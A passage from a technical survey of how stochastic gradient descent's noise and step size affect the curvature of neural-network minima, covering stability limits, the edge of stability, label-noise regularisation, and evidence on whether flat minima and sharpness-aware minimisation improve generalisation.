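|---|---|
| Full batch | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.8125 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 |

With B = 1, nine out of ten steps leave the parameter unchanged, and the other one multiplies z by −4. This calculation does not involve a barrier.

At B = 3 the average squared distance stays constant, but the distance in a typical run shrinks by about 7% per step. The average doesn't shrink because rare batches with two or three curved examples move a few runs far out.

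The per-example gradients at displacement z have variance Var(h)z², which is zero at the minimum and grows in proportion to the loss, as in the loss-weighted formula. Noise of constant strength, as in the calculation based on C = H, would spread the parameter around the minimum but couldn't make the minimum unstable.

### A limit on the Frobenius norm

Wu and colleagues extend this argument to many parameters. They take a network with one output, trained with squared error, and replace it with its linear approximation at a minimum where the loss is zero. They call the minimum linearly stable if the average loss of SGD on this approximation never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value.

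The average loss after one step has a part due to the full-batch gradient, which is never negative, and a part due to noise, which is (η²/2B) Tr(HC). To bound the noise part, they define

μ = Tr(CG) / (2L ‖G‖_F²)

This is the cosine similarity between C and G multiplied by the ratio of their sizes, ‖C‖_F/(2L‖G‖_F). Both numbers are 1 if C = 2LG. At a zero-loss minimum H = G, so if μ is at least μ₀ throughout the linear approximation, the average loss after a step is at least η²μ₀‖H‖_F²/B times the loss before it. SGD can therefore stay only at minima where

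‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) √(B/μ₀)

Since the proof drops the full-batch part, satisfying this inequality doesn't guarantee stability. In the one-dimensional example, μ = Var(h)/H² = 9. The inequality requires a batch size of at least 2.25, but the exact calculation requires at least 3.

Gradient descent is stable if the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is at most 2/η. This allows ‖H‖_F to be as large as 2√d/η, which grows with the number of parameters d, while the limit on ‖H‖_F for SGD does not. The difference is smaller for real networks, whose Hessians have few large eigenvalues. For example, with η = 0.1, gradient descent is just stable when the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 20 and the rest near zero, which gives a Frobenius norm of 63. With B = 16 and μ₀ = 1, the limit for SGD is 40.

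The limit depends on η and B separately, not only through the noise scale η/B. Doubling both leaves η/B unchanged but lowers the allowed ‖H‖_F by a factor of 1.41.

Isotropic noise gives a much weaker constraint. Wu and colleagues compare noise with covariance 2LH to isotropic noise of the same total variance, so both grow with the loss. The constraint for isotropic noise is Tr H ≤ √(dB)/η, which loosens as the number of parameters d increases.

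### When the alignment condition holds

The condition μ ≥ μ₀ is weaker than any of the formulas for C, because it requires only enough noise in the steep directions. Wu and colleagues show that, for the uncentred covariance, μ is at least as large as a number γ that measures how evenly the examples affect the network. To compute γ, they take the squared length of each example's output gradient, with extra weight on the steep directions, and divide the smallest by the average.

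This argument doesn't require the errors to be similar across examples. Wu and colleagues found that this similarity never held in practice, which casts doubt on the derivations that assume it. In a fully connected network and a convolutional network, γ stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.35 during training. Wu and colleagues also proved lower bounds on μ for linear networks with normally distributed inputs and for networks that train only their last layer.

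In their small convolutional networks, μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold. The first version of *When does SGD favor flat minima?* (Wu, Zhang and Su, 2022) gives lower values for large image classifiers, about 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.1 on a two-class subset. The limit on ‖H‖_F is ten times looser at μ₀ = 0.01 than at μ₀ = 1. The number of outputs may partly explain these lower values, since equal and uncorrelated errors across ten outputs make C only a tenth of 2LG.

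### Tests of the limit

If stability sets the curvature, networks of different sizes trained with the same η and B should have similar Frobenius norms. In the first version's convolutional networks, ‖H‖_F rose only from about 7.6 to 8.6 as the number of parameters increased from 10,000 to a million. The published version also reports that Tr H increased significantly with network size. Stability therefore doesn't limit every measure of sharpness, and this theorem can't support a claim about Tr H.

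Wu and colleagues then trained VGG networks and ResNets on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, using squared error and no explicit regularisation. The measured norms were close to the limit for some networks, especially VGG-16 and VGG-19. They were closer for smaller batches, as expected, because noise then dominates the full-batch part that the proof drops.

In one test of this instability, networks were trained with gradient descent and then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. The minimum was stable for gradient descent, so any departure had to come from SGD's noise. The average loss grew exponentially, and SGD reached a high-loss region within ten steps, even for VGG-19 and a 110-layer ResNet. Barrier-crossing formulas, by contrast, predict escape times that can be longer than a whole training run.

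Such fast departures happen only at minima above the stability limit. The theorem doesn't determine which of the minima below the limit SGD will reach, or where it goes after leaving an unstable one. Wu and colleagues also found that the loss kept growing exponentially even far from the minimum, where the linear approximation no longer applies, but did not explain why.

### The edge of stability

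Stability affects training long before the parameters are near a minimum. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked λ₁ while training networks with full-batch gradient descent. While λ₁ was below 2/η, it tended to rise, which they call progressive sharpening. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, λ₁ rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

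λ₁ stops rising near 2/η at ordinary learning rates. In a small fully connected network with η = 0.01, λ₁ reached the threshold of 200, and the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest eigenvector with growing amplitude. About 215 steps later the training loss spiked, but it came back down and continued to fall unevenly while λ₁ hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, λ₁ immediately rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

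These runs have no gradient noise, yet a larger learning rate still leads to lower curvature. The link Jastrzębski and colleagues found between learning rate and curvature is therefore weaker evidence for an effect of noise than it first appears. The runs also fit badly with the idea that training moves towards flat regions, since the curvature rises until instability stops it rising further.

With cross-entropy, λ₁ typically drops again at the end of training, because the loss has little curvature in the logits once the network is confident about every example. Cohen and colleagues don't know why progressive sharpening occurs, and they don't claim that λ₁ is connected to generalisation.

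### The edge for small batches

Under SGD, λ₁ generally settles below 2/η, and smaller batches make it lower still. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose a different quantity that does settle at 2/η, which they call Batch Sharpness:

E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²]

Here H_B is the Hessian of the loss on the batch that produced the gradient g_B. The ratio is the average curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient, with more weight on large gradients. If the batch losses are quadratic, a step lowers its own batch's loss on average exactly when Batch Sharpness is below 2/η.

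In experiments with fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while λ₁ settled at a lower level that depended on the batch size. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size at this point made the loss spike before training stabilised again. Since λ₁ was below 2/η both before and after the change, a limit on λ₁ alone would not have predicted the spike.

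The loss can oscillate even when training is not at this edge, because gradient noise also makes the parameters oscillate around a flat minimum. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish the two cases by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch size. Oscillations caused by noise get only somewhat larger, whereas at the edge the change moves the parameters into a different region.

They also state a theorem that the average squared batch gradient grows exponentially if Batch Sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a margin proportional to η. The one-dimensional example shows that the theorem needs further conditions. With B = 4 and η = 0.55, Batch Sharpness is 3.77, above the threshold 2/η of 3.64, yet each step multiplies the average squared distance, and with it the average squared gradient, by 0.88. The margin can't account for this, because it becomes negligible when all curvatures are multiplied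 by a large number and η is divided by the same number. The agreement between Batch Sharpness and 2/η is better read as a regularity in trained networks than as an exact stability limit.

Andreyev and Beneventano also compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus artificial noise. Under SGD, λ₁ settled well below 2/η. It didn't with isotropic noise or with noise that had a separate variance for each weight. Randomly reweighting the training examples did reproduce the low plateau. They conclude that the variation of the Hessian between batches is essential. But the first two kinds of noise lack the full covariance of SGD noise, so the missing correlations between weights could also explain the result, as they did in Zhu and colleagues' escape experiments.

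### How noise lowers the plateau

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) derives how far below 2/η the largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ₁, settles. Let x be the displacement along its eigenvector u₁. Training raises λ₁ at a rate p, and oscillation along u₁ lowers it at a rate ½qx², where q is larger if λ₁ changes quickly as the parameters move. The two effects balance when the average of x² is 2p/q.

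Without noise, x² stays constant at λ₁ = 2/η, where every step just reverses the sign of x. Gradient noise adds η²u₁ᵀCu₁/B to the average of x² at each step. To keep that average constant, the steps themselves must then shrink x slightly, which requires λ₁ to be below 2/η. The result is

2/η − λ₁ ≈ (ηq/4p) × u₁ᵀCu₁/B

This formula depends on C only through the noise variance along the steepest direction, so the rest of C's relation to H doesn't affect the result.

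Liao and colleagues trained networks with squared error on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, so that 2/η = 200. In a fully connected network, λ₁ settled at 207.8 with full batches and 190.8 with batches of 50, and in a convolutional network it settled at about 202 and 131. The formula predicts a gap proportional to 1/B, and in the fully connected network the gap shrank as B to the power −1.27. The size of the gap is a weaker test, because the prediction is sensitive to how they measure p.

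Andreyev and Beneventano found no single power law for the gap in their networks, and the plateau depended on the path training had taken. The formula treats p, q and C as constant while training is at the edge, so it can't capture this dependence. Both groups used plain SGD on image classification. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) studies training with momentum.

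### A penalty on gradient fluctuations

Step size also matters when training is stable. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηg. Descending L continuously for a time η would move them by about −ηg + ½η²Hg, because the gradient changes along the way. Continuous descent on L + (η/4)|g|² instead matches the gradient descent step to second order in η, because the gradient of the extra term is (η/2)Hg.

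Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this calculation to SGD that uses each example once per epoch. Averaged over all orders of the batches, the parameters after one epoch lie close to the continuous path on the modified loss

L + (η/4) × average of |g_B|²

The average of |g_B|² is |g|² plus the total noise variance, which is Tr C/B for small batches. At a minimum of L, where g = 0, the penalty is therefore (η/4B) Tr C. The same expression gives the average excess loss around a single minimum. Along a connected surface of minima, L is constant, so the gradient of the penalty alone determines the direction of drift, and the parameters move towards smaller Tr C.

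If C = cH with the same c all along the surface, the drift towards smaller Tr C also reduces Tr H. For example, consider a network with two weights, a and b, whose output is ab, trained on labels with mean 1 and variance 1. Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum with the same loss, and there Tr C = Tr H = a² + b². From a = 4 and b = 0.25, the parameters drift towards a = b = 1, and the trace falls from about 16 to 2. With η = 0.01 and B = 1, a takes roughly 37,000 steps to fall to 1.1. Halving the learning rate quadruples that number, because it halves both the penalty and the length of each step.

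When Smith and colleagues added the penalty to the loss explicitly, test accuracy improved at small learning rates, closing the gap to larger ones. Their derivation requires Nη/B, the learning rate times the number of batches per epoch, to be small, which they call an extreme approximation. With 50,000 examples, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, Nη/B is about 39. The result also describes the average over many runs, not the path of any single run.

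### Fresh noise in the labels

The penalty is zero at every minimum where the network fits all its training examples exactly, because C is zero there. Ordinary SGD therefore stays at such a minimum if it is stable, even if others on the surface are flatter. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, study a variant whose gradient noise persists at these minima. At every step it adds a fresh random error of +σ or −σ to each label in the batch before computing the gradient.

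With squared error and one output, the added noise has covariance σ²G per example. At a zero-loss minimum G = H, so the covariance is σ²H, with the same σ² at every such minimum. The claim that curvature-shaped noise leads to flat minima is clearest in this setting.

The drift comes from the spread of the parameters across the valley. For small η, label noise gives them a variance of ησ²/(2B) in every curved direction. This spread raises the average loss by ησ²/(4B) Tr H. The increase is larger where the valley is narrower, so on average the parameters drift toward wider parts of the valley.

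Blanc and colleagues proved a local version of this result in 2020. By Damian and colleagues' account, they showed that label-noise SGD moves away from a zero-loss minimum unless Tr H is stationary there among zero-loss solutions. But their proof covers only a movement too small to affect the network's predictions. Damian and colleagues follow the drift over longer distances and prove that the parameters come close to a stationary point of L + (ησ²/B)R, with

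R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

For small learning rates, R is ¼ Tr H. For larger ones, it penalises large eigenvalues disproportionately, because finite steps increase the spread in steep directions. At η = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.26, compared with 0.25 under ¼ Tr H, but an eigenvalue of 19 contributes 15, compared with 4.75. The contribution becomes infinite when an eigenvalue reaches 2/η, where gradient descent becomes unstable, although the theorem only covers learning rates below this stability limit.

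The theorem assumes that training starts close to a solution with nearly zero loss. It also guarantees only a stationary point of the regularised loss, which may not be the flattest solution. Most training programs don't redraw the labels at each step. If a network memorises a fixed set of noisy labels, the errors disappear and the drift stops.

HaoChen and colleagues proved that label noise has a different benefit in a particular form of linear regression, where it leads to the correct sparse solution, one with few non-zero weights, even when there are more parameters than data points. *What happens after SGD reaches zero loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) also analyses how noise moves the parameters among zero-loss solutions. Xu and colleagues point out that these studies of label noise all consider networks with a single output.

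### Unequal noise and sharper minima

With several outputs, the noise can differ from one to another, and the drift then no longer has to reduce Tr H. Suppose the network's remaining errors are label noise with covariance V, independent of the input. As in the residual-covariance formula, C is the average of JᵀVJ, where the rows of J are the gradients of the outputs, and H is the average of JᵀJ. Let v_k and q_k be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of V, and let T_k be the average of |Jᵀq_k|². Then

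Tr H = Σ_k T_k and Tr C = Σ_k v_k T_k

No T_k is negative, so replacing every v_k by the smallest or the largest of them gives

λ_min(V) Tr H ≤ Tr C ≤ λ_max(V) Tr H

If all the v_k are equal, a smaller Tr C means a smaller Tr H. If they differ, Tr C can fall while Tr H rises, because curvature can move from noisier outputs to less noisy ones.

The linear networks that Xu and colleagues study have minima of every sharpness above some lowest value, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes the curvature but not the output. They assume that SGD with a small learning rate selects the minimum with the smallest Tr C.

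A network with two layers, two inputs and two outputs shows the effect. The inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the targets are the inputs plus label noise. The flattest minimum has Tr H = 8 regardless of the label noise.

| Noise variances of the two outputs | Tr C at the flattest minimum | Tr C at the selected minimum | Tr H at the selected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
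| 1 and 0.01 | 4.04 | 3.13 | 18.7 |
| 1 and 0.0001 | 4.00 | 2.86 | 145.7 |

In the last row, a minimum 18 times sharper has only 29% less noise. In the selected solution, the first layer passes on a weak signal for the quiet output, and the second layer amplifies it. The weak signal reduces the noise in the second layer's gradients, and the amplification adds little noise because the quiet output has hardly any.

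For many layers, if the noise has standard deviations of 1 and s, the selected minimum is sharper than the flattest one by a factor of about (1 + s)²/(4s). Xu and colleagues give a factor of 1/s for small s, which is four times too large because they understate the trace at the flattest minimum. At s = 0.01 the correct factor is about 25. The overall strength of the noise affects how quickly the parameters reach the selected minimum, but not which minimum it is.

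### Experiments with unequal noise

Xu and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network with noise of standard deviation 10 on both outputs, or 10 on one and 0.1 on the other. Tr H settled at its lowest possible value with equal noise but rose well above that with unequal noise. The rise stopped when they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, so the effect differs from progressive sharpening, which happens without gradient noise. In a similar matrix problem, networks that started with very different sharpness all converged to the same value, so whether sharpness rose or fell during training depended on its starting value.

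They also compared equal and unequal noise in small non-linear networks, including a recurrent network and a transformer. Unequal noise led to a larger Tr H with both squared error and cross-entropy. The increase levelled off when the noise was extremely unequal, which they attribute to slow convergence.

These experiments support the direction of the effect but don't show how large it is in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues added the noise artificially, and in most comparisons its variance differed by a factor of 10,000 between outputs. They didn't measure the natural imbalance between easy and hard words in a trained language model.

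The theory also assumes a small learning rate, so it leaves out the stability limits. In the last row of the table, the selected minimum has λ₁ = 72 and the flattest has λ₁ = 2. With η = 0.1, gradient descent is unstable wherever λ₁ exceeds 20, so SGD couldn't stay at the selected minimum even though the penalty pushes the parameters towards it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a large learning rate might suppress the sharpening and that their model can't explain the edge of stability.

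## Whether flat minima generalise better

Even if SGD reliably ends in flat minima, this helps on new data only if flat minima generalise better. Sharpness might predict which networks generalise without affecting how well they do so, or lowering sharpness might improve generalisation. Gradient noise might also be necessary for the benefit, in which case training without noise should do worse.

### Why flatness might help

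Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a flat minimum is a simple solution. They relied on the principle of minimum description length, by which a model that takes fewer bits to write down should generalise better. For example, suppose a weight lies between −1 and 1, and rounding it may raise the loss by at most 0.005. If the curvature is 1, the weight can be off by 0.1, so ten values are enough and the weight takes 3.3 bits. If the curvature is 100, it can be off by only 0.01 and takes 6.6 bits.

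The number of bits needed to describe the weights grows with the logarithm of the curvature, so one very sharp direction adds little to the total. The argument gives little reason to care about the largest eigenvalue λ₁ in particular. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also didn't think flatness alone was enough. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they argued that a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

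PAC-Bayes bounds provide a more formal reason. They limit the test error of a network whose weights carry random noise. Before seeing the data, one chooses a probability distribution over the weights, the prior. After training, one chooses a second distribution centred on the trained weights θ, the posterior. The bound penalises the distance between the two. If both are normal with variance σ² per weight, and the prior is centred on zero, a common form of the bound is

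test error ≤ training error + √[(|θ|²/(2σ²) + ln(2√N/p))/(2N)]

Both errors are averages over the noise, and the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of N training examples. With N = 50,000, |θ| = 50 and p = 0.05, the last term is 0.22 if the training error stays low under noise with σ = 0.5. If the training error stays low only up to σ = 0.1, the last term is 1.12, and the bound guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

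Flatness matters because adding noise of variance σ² to the weights raises the average loss around a minimum by ½σ² Tr H, so a smaller Tr H allows a larger σ. But the bound depends on |θ|/σ, so large weights can cancel the benefit of flatness. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) write in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that almost all existing bounds are too loose to be informative for current networks, although Dziugaite and Roy obtained a meaningful one in 2017 by optimising the posterior. A quantity can appear in a valid bound and still predict generalisation poorly. For example, the VC dimension, a classical measure of model capacity, appears in such bounds, but Jiang and colleagues found that networks with a larger VC dimension tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

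### The large-batch experiments

The modern interest in flat minima comes largely from Keskar and colleagues, who trained six networks with batches of 256 and with batches of 10% of the training data. They used the Adam optimiser, repeated each run from five starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched for the highest loss in a small box around the solution, and expressed its rise above the loss at the solution as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. The table shows the averages for the larger of two similar sets of boxes.

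| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
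| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

In all six cases, the large-batch solution was much sharper and less accurate. But a larger increase in sharpness didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On MNIST, sharpness rose by a factor of 167 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while in the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose by a factor of 9 and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. The tasks differ in difficulty, so this comparison is only suggestive.

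Keskar and colleagues also started large-batch runs from the weights small-batch training had reached after each epoch. Starting from an early epoch didn't help, but starting from a later one gave flatter and more accurate solutions. This fits the finding of Yang and colleagues that the early part of training determines which valley SGD ends in.

Another of their experiments weakens the link between sharpness and generalisation, because sharpness differed greatly between large and small batches while accuracy barely changed. When they trained the deep CIFAR-10 network on randomly shifted, rotated and reflected images, it reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 469. They did not report the small-batch value but described it as similar to the earlier ones, which would make it about fifty times lower.

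Others questioned whether large batches have to generalise worse. With 50,000 images, an epoch contains 195 updates at a batch size of 256 but 10 at 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes training large-batch models for longer. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work that attributed the generalisation gap to the small number of updates and removed it by adjusting that number. It also reports that careful learning-rate schedules allowed batches of up to 8,192 images on ImageNet without loss of accuracy. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but the loss can level off long before the weights stop moving in flat directions.

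### One function, many values of sharpness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a basic objection to the claim that flat minima generalise better. Many networks can compute exactly the same function with different weights, and these versions can have very different sharpness. They generalise equally well because they give the same output for every input.

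The network with two weights and output f = abx shows this. Let the input x have variance 1 and let the target be x, so that every point with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. The Hessian there is

H = [b², ab; ab, a²]

and its trace is a² + b². At a = b = 1, Tr H is 2. At a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is 100.01, but the network still returns x for every x. H has only one non-zero eigenvalue at these points, so λ₁ and the Frobenius norm also rise fiftyfold.

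The same trick works in networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Multiplying the weights into a layer of ReLUs by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent version with λ₁, and therefore Tr H, as large as one likes. In deep networks, this rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once.

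Two other definitions of flatness also fail. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined it by the size of the connected region where the error stays roughly constant. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this region has infinite volume around every minimum with non-zero weights, so all these minima are equally flat. In the example, the region is an endless strip around the curve ab = 1. The box search of Keskar and colleagues fails because one can shrink the first layer until the search can set it to zero, which gives a network that ignores its input and has a high loss. Keskar and colleagues also used a variant of the search restricted to random directions, and Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar failure for it.

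The objection rules out the claim that sharp minima always generalise badly, but not the claim that the flattest minima generalise well. In the example, rescaling can raise Tr H without limit but can't lower it below 2. Weight normalisation, which uses only the direction of a weight vector v and stores its length separately, removes this lower limit for part of the network. As with batch normalisation, making v longer lowers the curvature with respect to v without changing the function, so the network can look flat in those directions whatever it has learned.

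A common reply, made by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, is that SGD probably wouldn't reach such artificially rescaled solutions, so sharpness could still be a useful predictor in practice. Stability supports this reply. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can't stay at a = 10, b = 0.1, because λ₁ there is five times the stability limit of 20. The drift towards smaller Tr C also moves this network back towards balanced weights, though unequal label noise can drive other networks towards unbalanced ones. However, if sharpness is informative only among the solutions that a particular training method reaches, it can't by itself explain why one function generalises better than another.

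### Measures that ignore rescaling

Another answer is to change the measure. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. If weight wᵢ receives normally distributed noise with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|, the average rise in loss near a minimum is

½ρ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢwᵢ²

In the two-weight example this is ½ρ²(b²a² + a²b²), which equals ρ² wherever ab = 1, so the balanced and unbalanced versions have the same sharpness. The Takeuchi criterion, Tr(H⁻¹C), combines curvature with gradient covariance. Such rescaling does not change it either, because C and H change in the same way.

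Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show that adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the main weight rescalings in ResNets and vision transformers, but still depends on the size of the logits. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by 10 makes it more confident without changing the classes it predicts. The cross-entropy and its curvature then fall towards zero, so the network looks flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation.

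### Sharpness as a predictor

Jiang and colleagues made the first large comparison of measures that might predict generalisation. They varied the batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width of a convolutional network. Using three values for each of these seven settings gave 2,187 combinations, and they trained a network with each combination on CIFAR-10 until the cross-entropy reached about 0.01. Repeats and runs on house-number images brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

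They compared about 40 measures using Kendall's rank correlation τ, which is based on how often the network with the higher measure in a pair also has the larger generalisation gap (here, the difference between test and training error). τ is 1 if this is true of every pair, 0 if it is true of half and −1 if it is true of none. A measure could score well just by tracking one influential setting, such as depth, so they also calculated τ among networks that differ in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings.

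| Measure | τ over all networks | Average τ with one setting varied |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Bound from spectral norms of the weight matrices | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Bound from worst-case sharpness | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight's size | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with random errors of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

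Measures based on sharpness did best overall, with a τ of 0.48, which means that about 74% of pairs were in the right order. But much of this success came from settings whose effect is easy to predict without measuring anything. When only the learning rate varied, the best sharpness measure had a τ of 0.76, while assuming that a higher learning rate generalises better gave 0.73. Similar rules did better than sharpness for batch size (0.65 against 0.57) and dropout (0.97 against 0.15).

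Jiang and colleagues also tested whether sharpness helps predict the generalisation gap when some of the settings are already known. They calculated how much sharpness reduces the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, given up to two types of setting. The reduction was at least 5%, similar to the reduction from knowing the true gap with random errors of 5 points added. This is some evidence that sharpness provides information that the settings don't, although five or more other settings still varied in the test.

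Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues objected to judging measures of generalisation by their average performance, because a good theory shouldn't fail badly in particular cases (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020). They compared pairs of networks that differed in one setting, trained on CIFAR-10 or house-number images. They repeated each comparison with many random seeds and discarded differences small enough to be chance. Each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings for which it wrongly predicted, on every seed, which network would generalise better. Some PAC-Bayes measures of flatness were still reliable over much of the range of settings. They predicted the effect of depth well in some comparisons, such as three layers against four, but failed in others, mostly on CIFAR-10.

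Andriushchenko and colleagues studied the question in larger and more modern networks. They distinguished a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set, and mainly measured worst-case adaptive sharpness.

Neither hypothesis held for 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalised logits, sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or a related technique from the rest, but this grouping did not match their test errors. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest errors. The result was similar for 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions. Most of these versions had been fine-tuned on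 ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate versions, and the flatter ones did consistently worse on altered test images such as sketches. The flatter versions had been fine-tuned with higher learning rates, which lower sharpness but also damage useful features from pre-training.

Some of these ImageNet networks were not trained to near-zero training error, so their gradients could have distorted the sharpness measure. To check this, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks clearly did better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the logits were normalised. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68. They tested 12 definitions of sharpness and found no consistent support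 for either hypothesis.

Part of the disagreement with Jiang and colleagues probably comes from the choice of networks. They included networks of different depths, for which their best sharpness measure had a τ of 0.82, while Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded such comparisons. The studies also differed in which training techniques they varied. In both, sharpness depended strongly on the learning rate, so it predicts generalisation best where a higher learning rate helps.

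A simple model suggests that no single measure of sharpness can work for every problem. Suppose the prediction is Σᵢ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, so that input i has effective weight βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitable scaling, and inputs that are uncorrelated and of equal variance, average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, while worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. The weights (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have sums of 3 and 4 and largest values of 3 and 1, so the first pair of weights is flatter by the average-case measure and the second is flatter by the worst-case measure. The average-case measure suits problems in which only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits problems in which all matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such models on a problem of the first kind. The average-case measure had a τ of about 0.8 with test loss,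 and the two measures could rank the models in opposite orders.

### Lowering sharpness without improving accuracy

A correlation can't show that flatness causes good generalisation, because the learning rate or batch size might affect both. Kaur and colleagues looked for changes to training that lower λ₁ and checked whether those changes also improved test accuracy. In most of their experiments, they trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, to 99% training accuracy.

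With batches of 100, a higher learning rate lowered λ₁ and improved accuracy, as expected if flatter minima generalise better. With batches of 5,000, it lowered λ₁ just as reliably but no longer improved accuracy. Training with such large batches runs at the edge of stability, where the learning rate largely determines λ₁. Some small-batch networks were also much more accurate than large-batch networks with similar λ₁.

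Kaur and colleagues then raised the learning rate and batch size together, keeping the noise scale η/B fixed, and found that λ₁ fell while accuracy stayed the same. The stability limit of Wu and colleagues also sets a lower maximum Frobenius norm in this case. In another experiment, on clothing images, more dropout kept lowering λ₁, but accuracy improved only up to a dropout rate of about 0.2 and eventually got worse. At high learning rates, batch normalisation improved accuracy but left λ₁ nearly unchanged.

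These results suggest that λ₁ alone doesn't explain generalisation. Kaur and colleagues note that the results may not apply to other measures such as Tr H. Changing the batch size or dropout also affects training in many other ways, so a separate harm could hide a benefit from lower curvature.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), intervenes more directly by trying to lower both the loss and its sharpness. The ideal version minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. The practical version moves the weights a distance ρ along the batch gradient to raise the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step.

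At a minimum, the highest loss within distance ρ is approximately L + ½ρ²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, so ideal SAM on the full dataset penalises λ₁. With a batch size of 1, it penalises the largest eigenvalue of each per-example Hessian. For squared error with one output, the per-example Hessian at a zero-loss minimum is ∇f∇fᵀ, whose only non-zero eigenvalue equals its trace. The average penalty over examples is then ½ρ² Tr H, so the two versions of SAM can favour different minima.

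Kaur and colleagues found that increasing SAM's radius ρ lowered λ₁ at every batch size, but improved accuracy only with small batches. With large batches, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. This could be because SAM with small batches penalises something closer to Tr H. The effect also depends on the architecture. With batch normalisation, SAM improved accuracy at both batch sizes, though Kaur and colleagues ran that test only once.

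SAM is therefore good evidence that a method designed to find flat minima can improve generalisation, but weaker evidence that flatness causes the improvement. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them, and could still generalise better.

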